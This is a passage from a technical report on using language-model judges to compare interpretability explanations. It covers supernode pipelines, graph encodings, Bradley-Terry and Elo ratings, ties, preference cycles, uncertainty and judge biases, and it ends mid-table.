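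Graphs are a natural candidate for images, since people usually read them as diagrams. In *Which Modality should I use*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 citation networks as text and GPT-4V the same networks as pictures, and asked each model to work out the missing category of one node. Text was slightly more accurate on all three datasets (0.81 against 0.77 on one of them), while pictures used less of the model's input limit. Larger nodes and clearer colours improved the results, and GPT-4V sometimes declined to answer because the prompt didn't explain what the colours meant. These models are old and the samples were small, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current judges. The effect of drawing style is still a reason for caution, because ratings based on diagrams also depend on how well the diagrams are drawn.

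### Turning a circuit into labelled groups

A circuit usually needs several kinds of processing before a judge can read it. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu) describes a pipeline that reduces a circuit from the small model Gemma 2 2B to a handful of labelled supernodes. Annotating one graph fully by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. The pipeline uses GPT-5 mini for every step and costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph, or about 60 cents for one with 585 features.

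It begins by describing each feature separately. GPT-5 mini reads five passages in which the feature is active, along with the words the feature makes the model most and least likely to produce. It then writes a label of up to five words and a short elaboration. The instructions distinguish features that represent a concept ("California") from features that prepare the model to produce the word ("say California").

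The pipeline then groups the features in three phases:

1. GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes supernodes and names them.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It assigns each one to an existing supernode, leaves it ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new supernode.
3. It refines the result by dropping irrelevant supernodes, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced features.

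At every step, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next words. Its instructions are to bring out the main meaning of the prompt and leave out features with no meaningful connection to it. This makes the result readable but also makes the circuit look tidier than it is. On prompts like the Dallas one, the pipeline leaves about 40% of the features ungrouped, and a judge that reads only the supernodes gets no information about them.

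Patel and colleagues checked the groups by comparing them with human annotations of 15 graphs, using two tests. In feature detection, a model reads a description of the supernode and picks its one member from ten feature descriptions. In text detection, the model reads the same description and picks the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
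|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |

The rows for 50 and 100 features are the fairest comparison because their supernodes are closest in size to the human ones. The pipeline scores clearly higher on feature detection but not on text detection. This is probably because feature detection matches written descriptions with each other, and the pipeline forms its groups from those same descriptions, while human annotators draw on more context, including the surrounding graph. Text detection uses actual passages, so the pipeline doesn't have this advantage. The results support the claim that the pipeline's groups are about as interpretable as human ones, but not that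 they are much better.

The test on capitals is closer to a test of faithfulness. The pipeline found the middle step, which was a US state in half of the prompts and a country in the other half, in 97 of 100 prompts. In two of the three failures the pipeline missed a relevant feature, and in the third the pruned graph had none. The researchers then patched the model by changing the activity of the features in the middle-step supernode. Switching the supernode off lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its strength raised it, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on prompts it had got wrong. This check supports one supernode per prompt but doesn't test the other labels or the connections between them.

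The pipeline did much worse on addition. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers by two parallel routes, one for exact single digits and one for the rough size of the sum. The pipeline annotated about 200 addition problems, producing 1,885 supernodes. Most were named after digits or symbols in the prompt, and only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. The supernodes on 20 of these graphs still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection, which shows that a group can be coherent and easy to recognise from its label without explaining anything about the computation.

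Part of the problem may be that the pipeline groups features by their descriptions alone. It doesn't use a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its influence on other features, although the underlying graph records that influence as edges.

One criterion in the same paper goes beyond the evidence given to the judge. To find interesting circuits, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 1,000 annotated graphs of Wikipedia sentences on five scales, including whether the supernodes form a genuine chain of reasoning steps. The judge's prompt has fields for the model's input and prediction, the supernodes and some of the most influential features, but none for edges, so the judge can only guess at a chain from the labels. The researchers used the scores to select ten graphs for manual review and found two of them interesting. That is a reasonable use for such guesses, but the scores alone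 would be weak evidence that any of the chains exist.

### What drives a group and what it promotes

ADAG groups components by their function in the circuit instead of by their descriptions. For each neuron and each prompt, it computes how much every token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely answer:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

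output contribution to answer j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the token's representation and yⱼ is the answer's score. Each formula multiplies the size of a cause by how sensitive the effect is to it.

Two neurons belong in the same group if they respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the answers. ADAG calculates an input similarity a and an output similarity b, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). Suppose that two neurons respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but affect the answers differently (b = 0.1). The ordinary average of a and b is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the neurons push the answers in opposite directions, the harmonic mean is 0. This helps to separate neurons that promote "Austin" from neurons that suppress it, even though both might be labelled "Texas capitals".

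Language models then write two descriptions of each group, one of what drives it and one of what it promotes or suppresses. Each description gets a score like the simulation score for feature labels, based on how well a model can predict the numbers from it. Arora and colleagues tested this using Llama 3.1 8B on eight groups that researchers had formed by hand for the Dallas question. For what drives a group, the model-written descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for an expert's. For what it promotes, the model-written descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The comparison somewhat favors the models because each of their scores is the best of 20 attempts.

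Interventions support several of the labels that ADAG produced without human help. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, as if the model had stopped at the middle step. Switching off most other groups individually had little effect.

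With the two descriptions, a list of ADAG groups shows a judge which words in the prompt activate each group and which answers it favours, even if the rendering has no room for edges. The list doesn't show how the groups influence each other, so the judge still needs edges to follow the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

### Writing the edges as text

There are many ways to write a graph as text, and the choice can affect how well a model reads it. In *Talk Like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) asked Google's PaLM 62B simple questions about small graphs. When asked which nodes were connected to a given node, the model was right 19.8% of the time if the text listed the edges as pairs, and 53.8% of the time if it listed each node's neighbours together. But the list of pairs did better when the question was whether a particular edge existed, scoring 45.8% against 39.6%.

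Format affects newer models less. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, separate three choices that earlier work often mixed together: how to number the nodes, how to organise the edges, and which syntax to use. They tested six models on 49 kinds of graph problem. The largest, gpt-oss-120B, reached about 88% accuracy with three of the four syntaxes, including plain text and JSON. On a typical task, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four syntaxes was 3.5 percentage points.

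Small models trained specifically on graph problems were the most sensitive. Their standard deviation was about 10 points, although most of that came from one syntax. They also lost accuracy when the researchers shuffled the edges, which scatters a node's neighbours across the list. Some had apparently learned shortcuts. In one type of problem, the right answer always divided the nodes into two blocks of consecutive numbers, and performance dropped when Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes.

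A judge of circuits could take a similar shortcut. If the rendering always lists supernodes in the order of the computation, the judge can infer a chain from the order without reading the edges. Shuffling the list and repeating the comparison would reveal this. Neither study shows how encoding affects verdicts, since graph problems have correct answers and explanation quality does not. An evaluator can at least ask the judge factual questions about each rendered circuit, such as which supernodes feed "say Austin", and discard encodings that the judge misreads.

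### The Dallas prompt at three lengths

The table shows how a length limit affects each format. It gives three explanations of the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", each cut at 20, 10 and 5 words, with any unfinished item removed. The keyword list is invented, but typical of a topic about US states. The feature labels are shortened from six that Patel and colleagues print for this prompt, in the same order. The circuit is the one Lindsey and colleagues found, written as sentences.

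| Limit | Keyword list | Feature labels | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | capital, state, city, Texas, Dallas, Austin, county, government, governor, population, Houston, north, located, largest, legislature, river, area, seat, region, south | Texas and Texas place names; "capital" in finance; major city names and lists; promotes capital cities after prepositions; promotes "governor" | Dallas activates Texas. Texas and capital together promote Austin. Dallas also promotes Austin directly. Suppressing Dallas yields other state capitals. |
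| 10 words | capital, state, city, Texas, Dallas, Austin, county, government, governor, population | Texas and Texas place names; "capital" in finance | Dallas activates Texas. Texas and capital together promote Austin. |
| 5 words | capital, state, city, Texas, Dallas | Texas and Texas place names | Dallas activates Texas. |

A real comparison would need explanations of the same model. These labels describe Gemma 2 2B and the circuit describes Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this mismatch doesn't change the effect of the cuts.

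In 20 words, the circuit description can cover the two-step route, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the result of an intervention. At that length, the feature labels already omit "Dallas (city)", which comes last in the paper's list, but include a feature that responds to "capital" in the financial sense. That label may be accurate, but it would puzzle a reader who wants to know about state capitals. The keyword list doesn't need all 20 words, so the rest are words such as "river" and "region".

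At 10 words, the circuit explanation omits the shortcut and the intervention. Its remaining claims are correct, but they imply that the two-step route is the whole mechanism. A judge might well prefer this version because it is simpler. The feature labels still show that a Texas feature was active, which is informative because the prompt never mentions Texas. However, they no longer include any feature that promotes capital cities. The keyword list keeps its ten strongest words, including the answer.

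At five words, the circuit no longer mentions capitals or Austin, so it doesn't explain the answer. The keyword list has also lost "Austin", but it still contains "capital", "state", "Texas" and "Dallas", and a judge can use US geography to infer the rest. If the judge then rates the list as a good account of how the model reached its answer, it is crediting the list with information the judge supplied.

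The best format therefore depends on both the question and the word limit. If the judge is asked which explanation better conveys the prompt's subject, the keyword list is a strong candidate at every length. If the judge is asked which better explains how the model reached "Austin", only the circuit gives an answer at 20 and 10 words, and no format does at 5.

Notation also affects what a word limit cuts. Written with arrows, all the circuit's connections fit into seven words: "Dallas → Texas; Texas + capital → Austin; Dallas → Austin". The 10-word limit no longer removes the shortcut, although the explanation system has done nothing differently. A token limit would also count the arrows and punctuation, and could give another result. If the evaluator saves space by removing the arrows and repeated names, only a keyword list remains: "Dallas, Texas, capital, Austin".

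None of these cuts affects whether the judge can detect a false circuit. The sentence "Dallas promotes Austin directly, without Texas" fits the prompt and the answer, and is within the 10-word limit. To reject it, the judge needs evidence from outside the explanation, such as Lindsey and colleagues' interventions on the "Texas" features.

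## Turning pairwise verdicts into Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings

An evaluator could ask the judge to score each explanation on its own, from 1 to 10, and average the scores, or ask it to compare explanations in pairs. Individual scoring takes fewer judgments, since eight systems need eight scores per document but form 28 pairs. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, give the usual reason for comparing pairs, which is that absolute scores are unreliable and can vary a lot between judges, while verdicts on pairs have agreed better with human ratings. Mixed formats add another reason, because a judge might give a keyword list a 7 by the standards of keyword lists and a circuit a 7 by the standards of circuits, which would bring back the problem with native scores.

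Pairwise verdicts don't record how good each item is or how far apart the two are, so scoring one item at a time (pointwise scoring) is still useful. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of conversations in which one conversation contains a planted flaw. Twenty-one judges assessed 100 such pairs both ways and were ranked by how well they did with each method. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.809, where 1 means an identical order. In pointwise scoring, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the sound conversation more than 4 points above the flawed one on average, while the three weakest judges scored it less than 1 point higher. This experiment ranked judges, so it is only indirect evidence about rankings of explanation systems. But knowing how good each item is matters for explanations too, because two useless explanations still produce a winner,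 and only a pointwise score can reveal that both are useless. Fathullah and Gales combine the two methods by treating each score as extra evidence about an item's strength, and this improved their rankings.

### The model and its scale

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system i a strength θᵢ and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects the result:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

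Equal strengths give 50%. A difference of 1 gives odds of e to 1, or 73%. To fit the model, the evaluator looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, these strengths maximize the log-likelihood:

log L = Σ [ wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j) + wⱼᵢ log P(j beats i) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of systems. At the maximum, every system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When all pairs have the same number of verdicts, the systems therefore rank by total wins, and the model adds only the spacing between them.

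Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so the evaluator has to fix the zero point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), lists two common choices, setting one system's strength to zero or making all strengths sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends the sum because it minimizes the total variance of the estimates. With that choice, the Elo rating is

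Rᵢ = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) · θᵢ ≈ 1500 + 173.7 θᵢ

A lead of 50 points means an expected win rate of about 57%, 100 points about 64% and 200 points about 76%. In Zheng and colleagues' 48 matched comparisons between feature-based and word-based topic models, the feature-based model leads by at least 50 points in 71% of comparisons, by more than 100 in half and by more than 200 in 21%. The average rating of 1500 does not indicate quality, since eight terrible systems would also average 1500.

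Some sets of verdicts have no finite solution. If one system wins every comparison, raising its strength always improves the fit, so its rating grows without limit. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, known since 1957, for a finite solution to exist: however the systems are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Evaluators can avoid the problem by adding a small penalty for large strengths, as Kargi and Salinas do in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). The size of a very large lead then depends partly on the penalty.

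### Joint fits and running updates

The Elo system began in chess, where it works differently. After each game, a player's rating changes by

R′ = R + k (S − P)

where S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), P is the win probability that the old ratings predicted, and k sets the size of the step. Later games count more, which makes sense for chess players, because they improve and decline.

Sequential Elo ratings depend on the order of the verdicts, even though the order should not matter when explanation systems don't change during an evaluation. Suppose two systems start at 1500, k is 32, and each system wins 50 of 100 comparisons. If system A's wins all come first, B finishes more than 400 points ahead. A joint Bradley-Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, so it rates the two systems equal regardless of verdict order. Topic judge uses a joint fit and takes only the rating scale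 from Elo.

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared a joint Bradley-Terry fit with sequential Elo on human votes about chatbots. They used about 245,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. When one chatbot usually beat a second, which usually beat a third, the joint fit ranked the three in that order 77% of the time and sequential Elo 68%. Elo better predicted votes that had not been used for fitting, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. The researchers attribute the joint fit's lower score to the very uneven number of votes per chatbot. On a smaller dataset with balanced match-ups, both methods scored 0.87. An evaluator who collects the same number of verdicts for every pair of explanation systems also has balanced match-ups, so the case for a joint fit is strong.

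### Ties

The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side. Other methods treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe two of them. In the Rao-Kupper model, the judge calls a tie when the difference it perceives is below a threshold η:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ − η))

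The Davidson model adds a term for ties, with ν controlling how common they are:

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)), where π = e^θ

In both, ties are most likely between systems of equal strength.

The choice can change the rating gap considerably. Suppose that system A wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead in Elo points | What sets the lead |
|---|---|---|
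| Half-wins | 70 | A has 60 points out of 100 |
| Rao-Kupper | 85 | A's wins and losses, each against all other outcomes |
| Davidson | 120 | A wins 2 to 1 when there is a winner |

The same verdicts may produce a 70-point lead under one treatment of ties and a 120-point lead under another, and neither lead is wrong. A report of ratings should therefore include the number of ties and how the evaluator handled them.

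A single tie parameter for all pairs may also not be enough. On Chatbot Arena data, Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the ties predicted by both standard models. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs reduced these errors by two orders of magnitude. This tendency could easily vary between pairs of explanations too. Two keyword lists may tie because they contain nearly the same words, while a keyword list and a circuit may tie because the judge can't compare them.

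### Three systems and a cycle

In an invented example, we fit ratings to 100 verdicts for each pair of three systems. One system produces feature labels, one keyword lists and one circuits. Labels beat both keyword lists and circuits 60–40, and keyword lists and circuits split 50–50.

Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a strength difference of ln(1.5) = 0.405, or 70 Elo points. Keywords and circuits must have equal ratings, and the three ratings must average 1500, so labels get 1547 and the other two get 1477. These ratings reproduce all three results exactly.

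Now suppose that labels beat keywords 60–40, keywords beat circuits 60–40, and circuits beat labels 60–40. Each system has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the best fit gives all three a rating of 1500 and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. All three predictions are wrong by 10 wins. A chi-square test measures the misfit by taking the squared error of each count, dividing it by the predicted count and adding up the results:

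χ² = 6 × (10² / 50) = 12

Fitting two free strengths to three win rates leaves 1 degree of freedom. If the Bradley-Terry model were right and the verdicts independent, a value this large would occur about once in 2,000 evaluations.

The table of ratings would not show this cycle. All three systems would be rated 1500, even though the judge has a clear preference in every pair. No set of strengths can represent a cycle, because under the Bradley-Terry model, if labels usually beat keywords and keywords usually beat circuits, labels must beat circuits more often than either. If the first two win rates are 60%, the model predicts 69% for the third. A rate of 55% would therefore also be evidence against the model, although it would not form a cycle. With eight systems, the fit summarizes 28 win rates in seven free parameters, so the ratings can hide much more misfit. Publishing the win rate for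 every pair alongside the ratings lets readers check for it.

A judge can make reasonable choices that form a cycle if its criterion changes with the formats it compares. It may prefer labels to keywords because labels state a theme that keywords leave the reader to infer, keywords to a circuit because keywords are easier to read, and a circuit to labels because only the circuit explains how the model reached its answer. These verdicts rest on three different criteria, so they don't produce a ranking. This is another reason to state one narrow criterion, although the judge may not follow it consistently.

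Cycles can also arise when the judge's criterion varies between documents instead of between formats. Suppose the judge ranks the systems labels > keywords > circuits on a third of the documents, keywords > circuits > labels on another third, and circuits > labels > keywords on the rest. The verdicts on each document are consistent, but over the whole set labels beat keywords, keywords beat circuits, and circuits beat labels, each on two thirds of the documents.

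Model judges show inconsistencies of this kind when they compare ordinary answers. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the problem significant even for GPT-4 and notes that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates had limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends tournaments over the common practice of comparing every system with one baseline. In the invented cycle, the format that comes first depends on the baseline. Labels come first when the baseline is keywords, keywords when it is circuits, and circuits when it is labels. A tournament removes this arbitrary choice, but the cycle still doesn't show in its ratings.

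Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure the problem in *Who can we trust?* with a cycle rate, the share of all triples whose majority preferences form a loop. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would have a rate of 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns for a triple are loops. A rate near 25% means the verdicts contain almost no ranking to recover.

### How far chance can move a rating

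Even a perfectly consistent judge produces ratings that depend on which documents the evaluator happened to draw. When K systems are equally strong and each pair has n independent verdicts, the variance of the estimated difference between two strengths is

Var(θᵢ − θⱼ) = 8 / (Kn)

The formula comes from adding up information, the inverse of variance. The direct comparisons between i and j supply n/4. Each of the other K − 2 systems provides an indirect route through its comparisons with i and with j. This route has two links, so it carries half as much information, n/8. The total is n/4 + (K − 2)n/8 = Kn/8.

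With eight systems and 100 verdicts per pair, as in topic judge, the difference between two ratings has a variance of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.1, or about 17 Elo points. A 95% interval extends about 34 points in each direction. Feature-based LDA's 60-point lead on summarized bills is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In the first version of the paper, the two versions of LDA are 20 points apart on Wikipedia articles, which is only 1.2 standard errors. Halving the error would take four times as many verdicts, or 11,200 instead of 2,800.

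The indirect routes greatly reduce the standard error, which would be 35 Elo points for two systems with 100 verdicts and no other opponents. But this benefit depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right, because an indirect route is informative only if preferences are transitive. In the invented cycle, the indirect evidence about labels and circuits contradicts the direct evidence.

An evaluator can also need fewer verdicts by choosing pairs carefully. Fathullah and Gales next compare the pair whose current order is most likely to be wrong, which favors items with similar estimated strengths. In their experiments on ranking machine-written texts, better selection cut the number of comparisons needed by about half.

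All these figures assume independent verdicts, and verdicts on the same document usually aren't. If a poem is mainly about an emotion that keyword lists can't express, the judge may choose feature labels in every comparison that uses the poem. Suppose that 100 verdicts on one pair of systems come from 25 documents, each judged four times with different prompts or renderings, and that the correlation ρ between verdicts on the same document is 0.5. The variance grows by a factor of

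1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

where m is the number of verdicts per document. The standard error rises from 35 to 55 points. If the four verdicts always agreed, the 100 verdicts would be worth only 25.

The remedy is to resample whole documents. The evaluator draws documents at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, keeps all the verdicts on each one, and refits the model. If a document is drawn twice, all its verdicts count twice. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a system's ratings gives its interval. Resampling single verdicts would separate verdicts on the same document and make the interval too narrow. Tang and colleagues address the same problem with a formula that groups errors by test item, because an ambiguous item can mislead many judges at once.

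### Format preference inside the strengths

None of these intervals covers a more basic difficulty. In the invented example, labels lead keywords by 70 points. The labels system may have found better themes, or the judge may simply like short phrases more than lists of words. To separate these possibilities, one could split each strength into the quality q of the system's content and the judge's preference b for its format:

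θᵢ = qᵢ + b(format of i)

If each system uses only one format, the verdicts can't determine this split. The evaluator can add any amount to b for feature labels and subtract it from q for every system that uses them without changing any θ or predicted probability.

| Labels system's lead in quality | Judge's preference for labels | Total lead | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70 | 0 | +70 | 60% |
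| 0 | +70 | +70 | 60% |
| −30 | +100 | +70 | 60% |

In the last row, the keyword system loses despite having better content. Statisticians call this kind of ambiguity an identification problem. More verdicts would make the estimate of the total lead more precise, but they would not show how much of the lead comes from content and how much from format.

The problem is a known property of the model. Fang and colleagues distinguish static covariates, which belong to a competitor and never change, from dynamic ones, which vary between comparisons. The strengths can always absorb the effect of a static covariate. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states the general condition in terms of matrix rank: a covariate's effect has no unique value if the pair of competing systems completely determines the covariate. Format meets this condition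 when every system has only one. Fathullah and Gales can estimate a judge's preference for one position, which they treat as a "home advantage", because the same system can appear first in one comparison and second in another.

Software may split ratings into a part explained by covariates, such as format, and a remainder, even when the data do not determine a unique split. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) makes the split unique by requiring the remainder to be uncorrelated with the covariates. If format is the only covariate, its effect is then the difference between the average ratings of the two format groups.

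Topic judge's ratings on congressional bills show how averaging ratings by format can mislead. With top features, the five keyword systems average 1482 and the three feature-based systems 1530, which would suggest a preference of about 49 points for feature labels. But each feature-based model is rated lower than its word-based counterpart, by 192, 86 and 73 points. The group average favors feature labels only because the two weakest systems, D-VAE and FASTopic, use keywords. Comparing matched pairs is a better way to estimate the format gap, but this requires assuming that the two versions found equally good topics.

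A stronger design renders each system in both formats, which turns format into a dynamic covariate. Suppose that the labels system, shown as labels, beats the keyword system, shown as keywords, by 60–40. The evaluator then swaps the formats by having a language model turn the labels into keywords and the keywords into a label-like phrase. Now the first system loses 45–55. In Elo points:

quality + format preference = 70

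quality − format preference = −35

The solution is a quality lead of about 18 points and a format preference of about 53 points, so most of the original lead came from the format.

This calculation assumes that conversion leaves the content unchanged. If the converting model adds or loses content, as a summarizer can, the calculation counts the effect of that change as format preference. The calculation also assumes that the format preference is the same for every system, which we can test by comparing the systems in the same format. If the 18 points are right, the first system should win about 53% of these comparisons, whether both sides appear as labels or both as keywords. A clear difference between the two win rates would mean that format and content interact, so no single number for format preference would be correct.

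Circuits are the hardest format to convert. Reducing a circuit to keywords removes its connections, and a topic can't be drawn as a circuit because it has no connections. A comparison of all three formats therefore can't separate the judge's preference for diagrams from the quality of the circuit method.

Topic judge's two renderings don't solve the problem either, because the judge never compares a summary with raw output.

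Even a well-estimated format preference is not necessarily a bias. If short phrases help people understand a document, a judge is right to prefer them, but the verdicts alone can't show whether the phrases help.

### Models with more than one judge

Using several judges protects against the quirks of any one of them, and changing the judge can shift a result by much more than the published intervals. Kargi and Salinas cite an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses model judges to compare chatbots' answers. Gemini 2.5's win rate was 79.0% ± 2 with one judge and 49.1% ± 2.5 with another, and its rank fell from second to eighth.

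The simplest way to combine judges is to pool their verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that pooling goes wrong when some judges are more discerning than others. They give each judge k a reliability γₖ:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If two systems differ in strength by 0.405, a judge with reliability γ = 2 prefers the better one 69% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 does so only 55% of the time. A judge with γ near 0 chooses almost at random, and the fit gives its verdicts little weight. Doubling every γ and halving every strength would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the model must have a fixed scale as well as a fixed zero point. At least two systems must also differ in strength, because γ has no effect on the predicted verdicts when all systems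 are equal.

Xu and colleagues simulated judges of unequal reliability and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true strengths. The intervals from their model did so close to 95% of the time. The intervals from pooled verdicts did so too rarely, and even less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they kept shrinking around estimates with a bias that more data did not remove.

Qian and colleagues use a similar model but fit it to the judges' stated probabilities instead of their choices, so a judge that gives one text a 55% chance of being better has less influence than one that gives it 95%. Their estimates of each judge's reliability correlated strongly with how rarely that judge produced cycles, even though the model was fitted without human ratings. The method needs several judges, because with only one, the reliability factor can't be separated from the texts' strengths.

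Both models measure a judge's reliability by how well its verdicts fit a single ranking shared by all the judges, so neither can detect a mistake that all the judges make. If nine judges prefer fluent phrases to keyword lists regardless of content, and a tenth ignores the format, the fit will probably rate the tenth as unreliable. Adding a separate format-preference term for each judge would help only partly. The verdicts could show that one judge likes labels 40 points more than another does, but the judges' average preference could still be counted as part of the systems' strengths, as it is with a single judge.

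### Matching the human scale

A judge can also rank systems in the right order but get the gaps between their ratings wrong. Kargi and Salinas compared ratings from eight model judges with ratings from human votes on 55 chatbots. The judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98, but the average error per chatbot was between 27.5 and 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge. The judges generally rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low.

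They trace most of this to the way verdicts discard information. Their judges scored both answers on six criteria from 1 to 10, and the sign of the average difference s decided the winner. A narrow win counted as much as a decisive one. Replacing each verdict with a probability keeps the difference:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−βs)

With β = 0.5, a difference of 0.5 points between two pointwise scores becomes a 56% win probability, and a difference of 3 points becomes 82%. β comes from human votes on chatbots other than the one being tested. Using these probabilities reduced the average error across judges from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points and barely affected the rankings.

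Qian and colleagues point out that when a judge's probabilities contradict each other, keeping only the winner of each comparison can give a better ranking than using the probabilities, because it discards noise along with detail.

Kargi and Salinas then put an interval around each rating using conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of an interval from past errors. It needs a calibration group of systems that have both a judge rating and a human rating. The procedure has three steps:

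1. For each calibration system, divide the absolute gap between the two ratings by the standard error of the judge rating.
2. Sort these n values. For a 90% interval, take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For a new system, report the judge rating plus or minus q standard errors.

With 27 calibration chatbots, q is the 26th smallest value. Intervals based on simple verdicts had median widths of 132 to 261 points, depending on the judge. Using probabilities instead reduced the median widths to between 74 and 143 points, and the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time.

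Such an interval accounts for the judge's systematic disagreement with people, which a standard error does not. The guarantee holds on average over new systems and requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration systems, meaning roughly that a new system could just as well have been one of the calibration group. A circuit method is not exchangeable with a group of topic models, because the judge may make errors on circuits that it never makes on keyword lists.

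Having too few systems is also a problem. With eight calibration systems, the position in step 2 is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight values. The method can then guarantee 90% coverage only with an infinitely wide interval. A finite interval requires human ratings for at least nine comparable systems, and one narrow enough to use probably requires many more.

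## Measuring and correcting bias from position, length and formatting

An evaluator can't tell from tournament verdicts how much of a system's lead comes from its format, but can measure a judge's preferences separately, using pairs of texts with the same content that differ in one surface property. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, so a consistent preference is evidence of bias.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from spring 2025 this way. The study compares nine strategies for running a judge, one of them a minimal prompt that serves as the baseline. Its 375 controlled pairs cover position, length, formatting and whether judges favour answers from their own model family. The bias score is

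b = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other text)

where the target is the first text, the longer text or the one with markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold type). A score of 0 means no bias. To put b on the rating scale, we can count ties as half-wins, so that the target wins a share of (1 + b)/2. A score of 0.68 then means an 84% win rate, or a lead of 288 Elo points for one of two texts with the same content.

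| Judge | Formatting bias | In Elo points | Length bias | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 346 | +0.40 | 147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 315 | +0.24 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 288 | −0.12 | −42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 147 | +0.44 | 164 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 35 | −0.04 | −14 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 (about 14 points) for every judge. For comparison, the largest lead with the first version of the topic judge was 287 points.

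### Position: small average bias, but many flips

In the position test, the judge sees the same text twice and can call a tie if it notices, so the test doesn't measure how often order decides between two different texts. Soumik measured this in another experiment, using 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human votes. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie when its two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 3% with a single order to 14% with both orders for Gemini Pro, and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Order therefore affected many verdicts even though the average bias was close to zero.

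Soumik also cites an early version of the JudgeSense benchmark, in which eight of nine judges almost always answered "A". Its creators have since withdrawn that version because it always put the correct answer first, so a perfect judge would also have answered "A" every time. For the rebuilt version, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) showed 25 judges every pair in both orders. The median rate of "A" answers was 51.8% on one task and 50.4% on the other. This is good evidence against a general lean towards the first answer, but a judge could still have a rate near 50% if it chose whichever answer came first in some pairs and whichever came second in others.

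Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted the flips themselves on 439 pairs. They subtracted the changes that occur when a judge receives the same prompt again:

excess = share of verdicts changed by swapping − share changed by repeating

| Judges | Excess flips per 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 21 |
| Five language models from 2026 | 1 to 6 |
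| Eight typed decision models | 8 to 24 |

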